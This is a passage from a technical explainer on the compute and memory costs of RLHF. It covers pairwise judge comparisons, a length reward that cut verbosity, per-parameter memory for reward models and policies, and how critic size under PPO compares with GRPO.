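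At these prices, the number of comparisons affects the cost more than a moderate change in the judge's size does. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* nevertheless compares all pairs of responses, to get a better training signal. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* compares every response with one fixed response from Gemma 4 31B, which also takes only one comparison per response. Its judge's shorter reasoning reduces the cost further.

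Because the judge receives only the final answer, it can't directly penalize long reasoning. Nano's responses quickly got longer during RLHF, mostly because the reasoning did. NVIDIA added a reward for being shorter than other responses to the same prompt, which cut verbosity by 30% without reducing accuracy.

Memory depends on total parameters. A frozen reward model needs 2 bytes per parameter at 16-bit precision, or 144 GB for 72 billion parameters. If gradients are 16-bit and optimizer values are 32-bit, training a model takes about 16 bytes per parameter in the setup Ouyang and colleagues describe, which uses the Adam optimizer and keeps a second, 32-bit copy of the weights. Training an 8-billion-parameter policy takes 128 GB, less than its frozen 72-billion-parameter reward model needs. The 235-billion-parameter judge needs 470 GB, even though it uses only 22 billion parameters per token.

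### The size of the critic

With PPO, developers also choose the size of the critic, which can differ from that of both the policy and the reward model. A better critic makes the policy's updates less noisy, but it doesn't change which responses the reward model favors. It also uses a lot of compute, because it has to train throughout the run and process every token, including the reasoning.

Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter critic for every policy. The table shows estimates of the resources larger models would have required with their 175-billion-parameter policy. These estimates include a frozen copy of the starting policy, which is needed for the KL penalty.

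| Reward model | Critic | Operations per token (billions) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6B | 6B | 1,810 | 3,258 |
| 175B | 6B | 2,148 | 3,596 |
| 175B | 175B | 3,500 | 6,300 |

Enlarging only the reward model would have added 19% to the computation and 10% to the memory. Enlarging the critic as well would have nearly doubled both. (The percentages are too high for the final InstructGPT models, which also trained on ordinary text during PPO.) Most of the extra computation and memory that discouraged OpenAI from using a larger reward model therefore came from the plan to start the critic from the reward model's weights. To pair a 175-billion-parameter reward model with a 6-billion-parameter critic, OpenAI would have had to start the critic from a different model, such as a small reward model trained for that purpose.

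GRPO removes this problem because it has no critic, so NVIDIA's pairings take much less compute than they would under the InstructGPT recipe. A 72-billion-parameter critic for an 8-billion-parameter policy would need 576 billion operations per token, nine times as many as the policy. Even with PPO, a developer could pair a large reward model with an 8-billion-parameter critic, which would need 64 billion operations per token.
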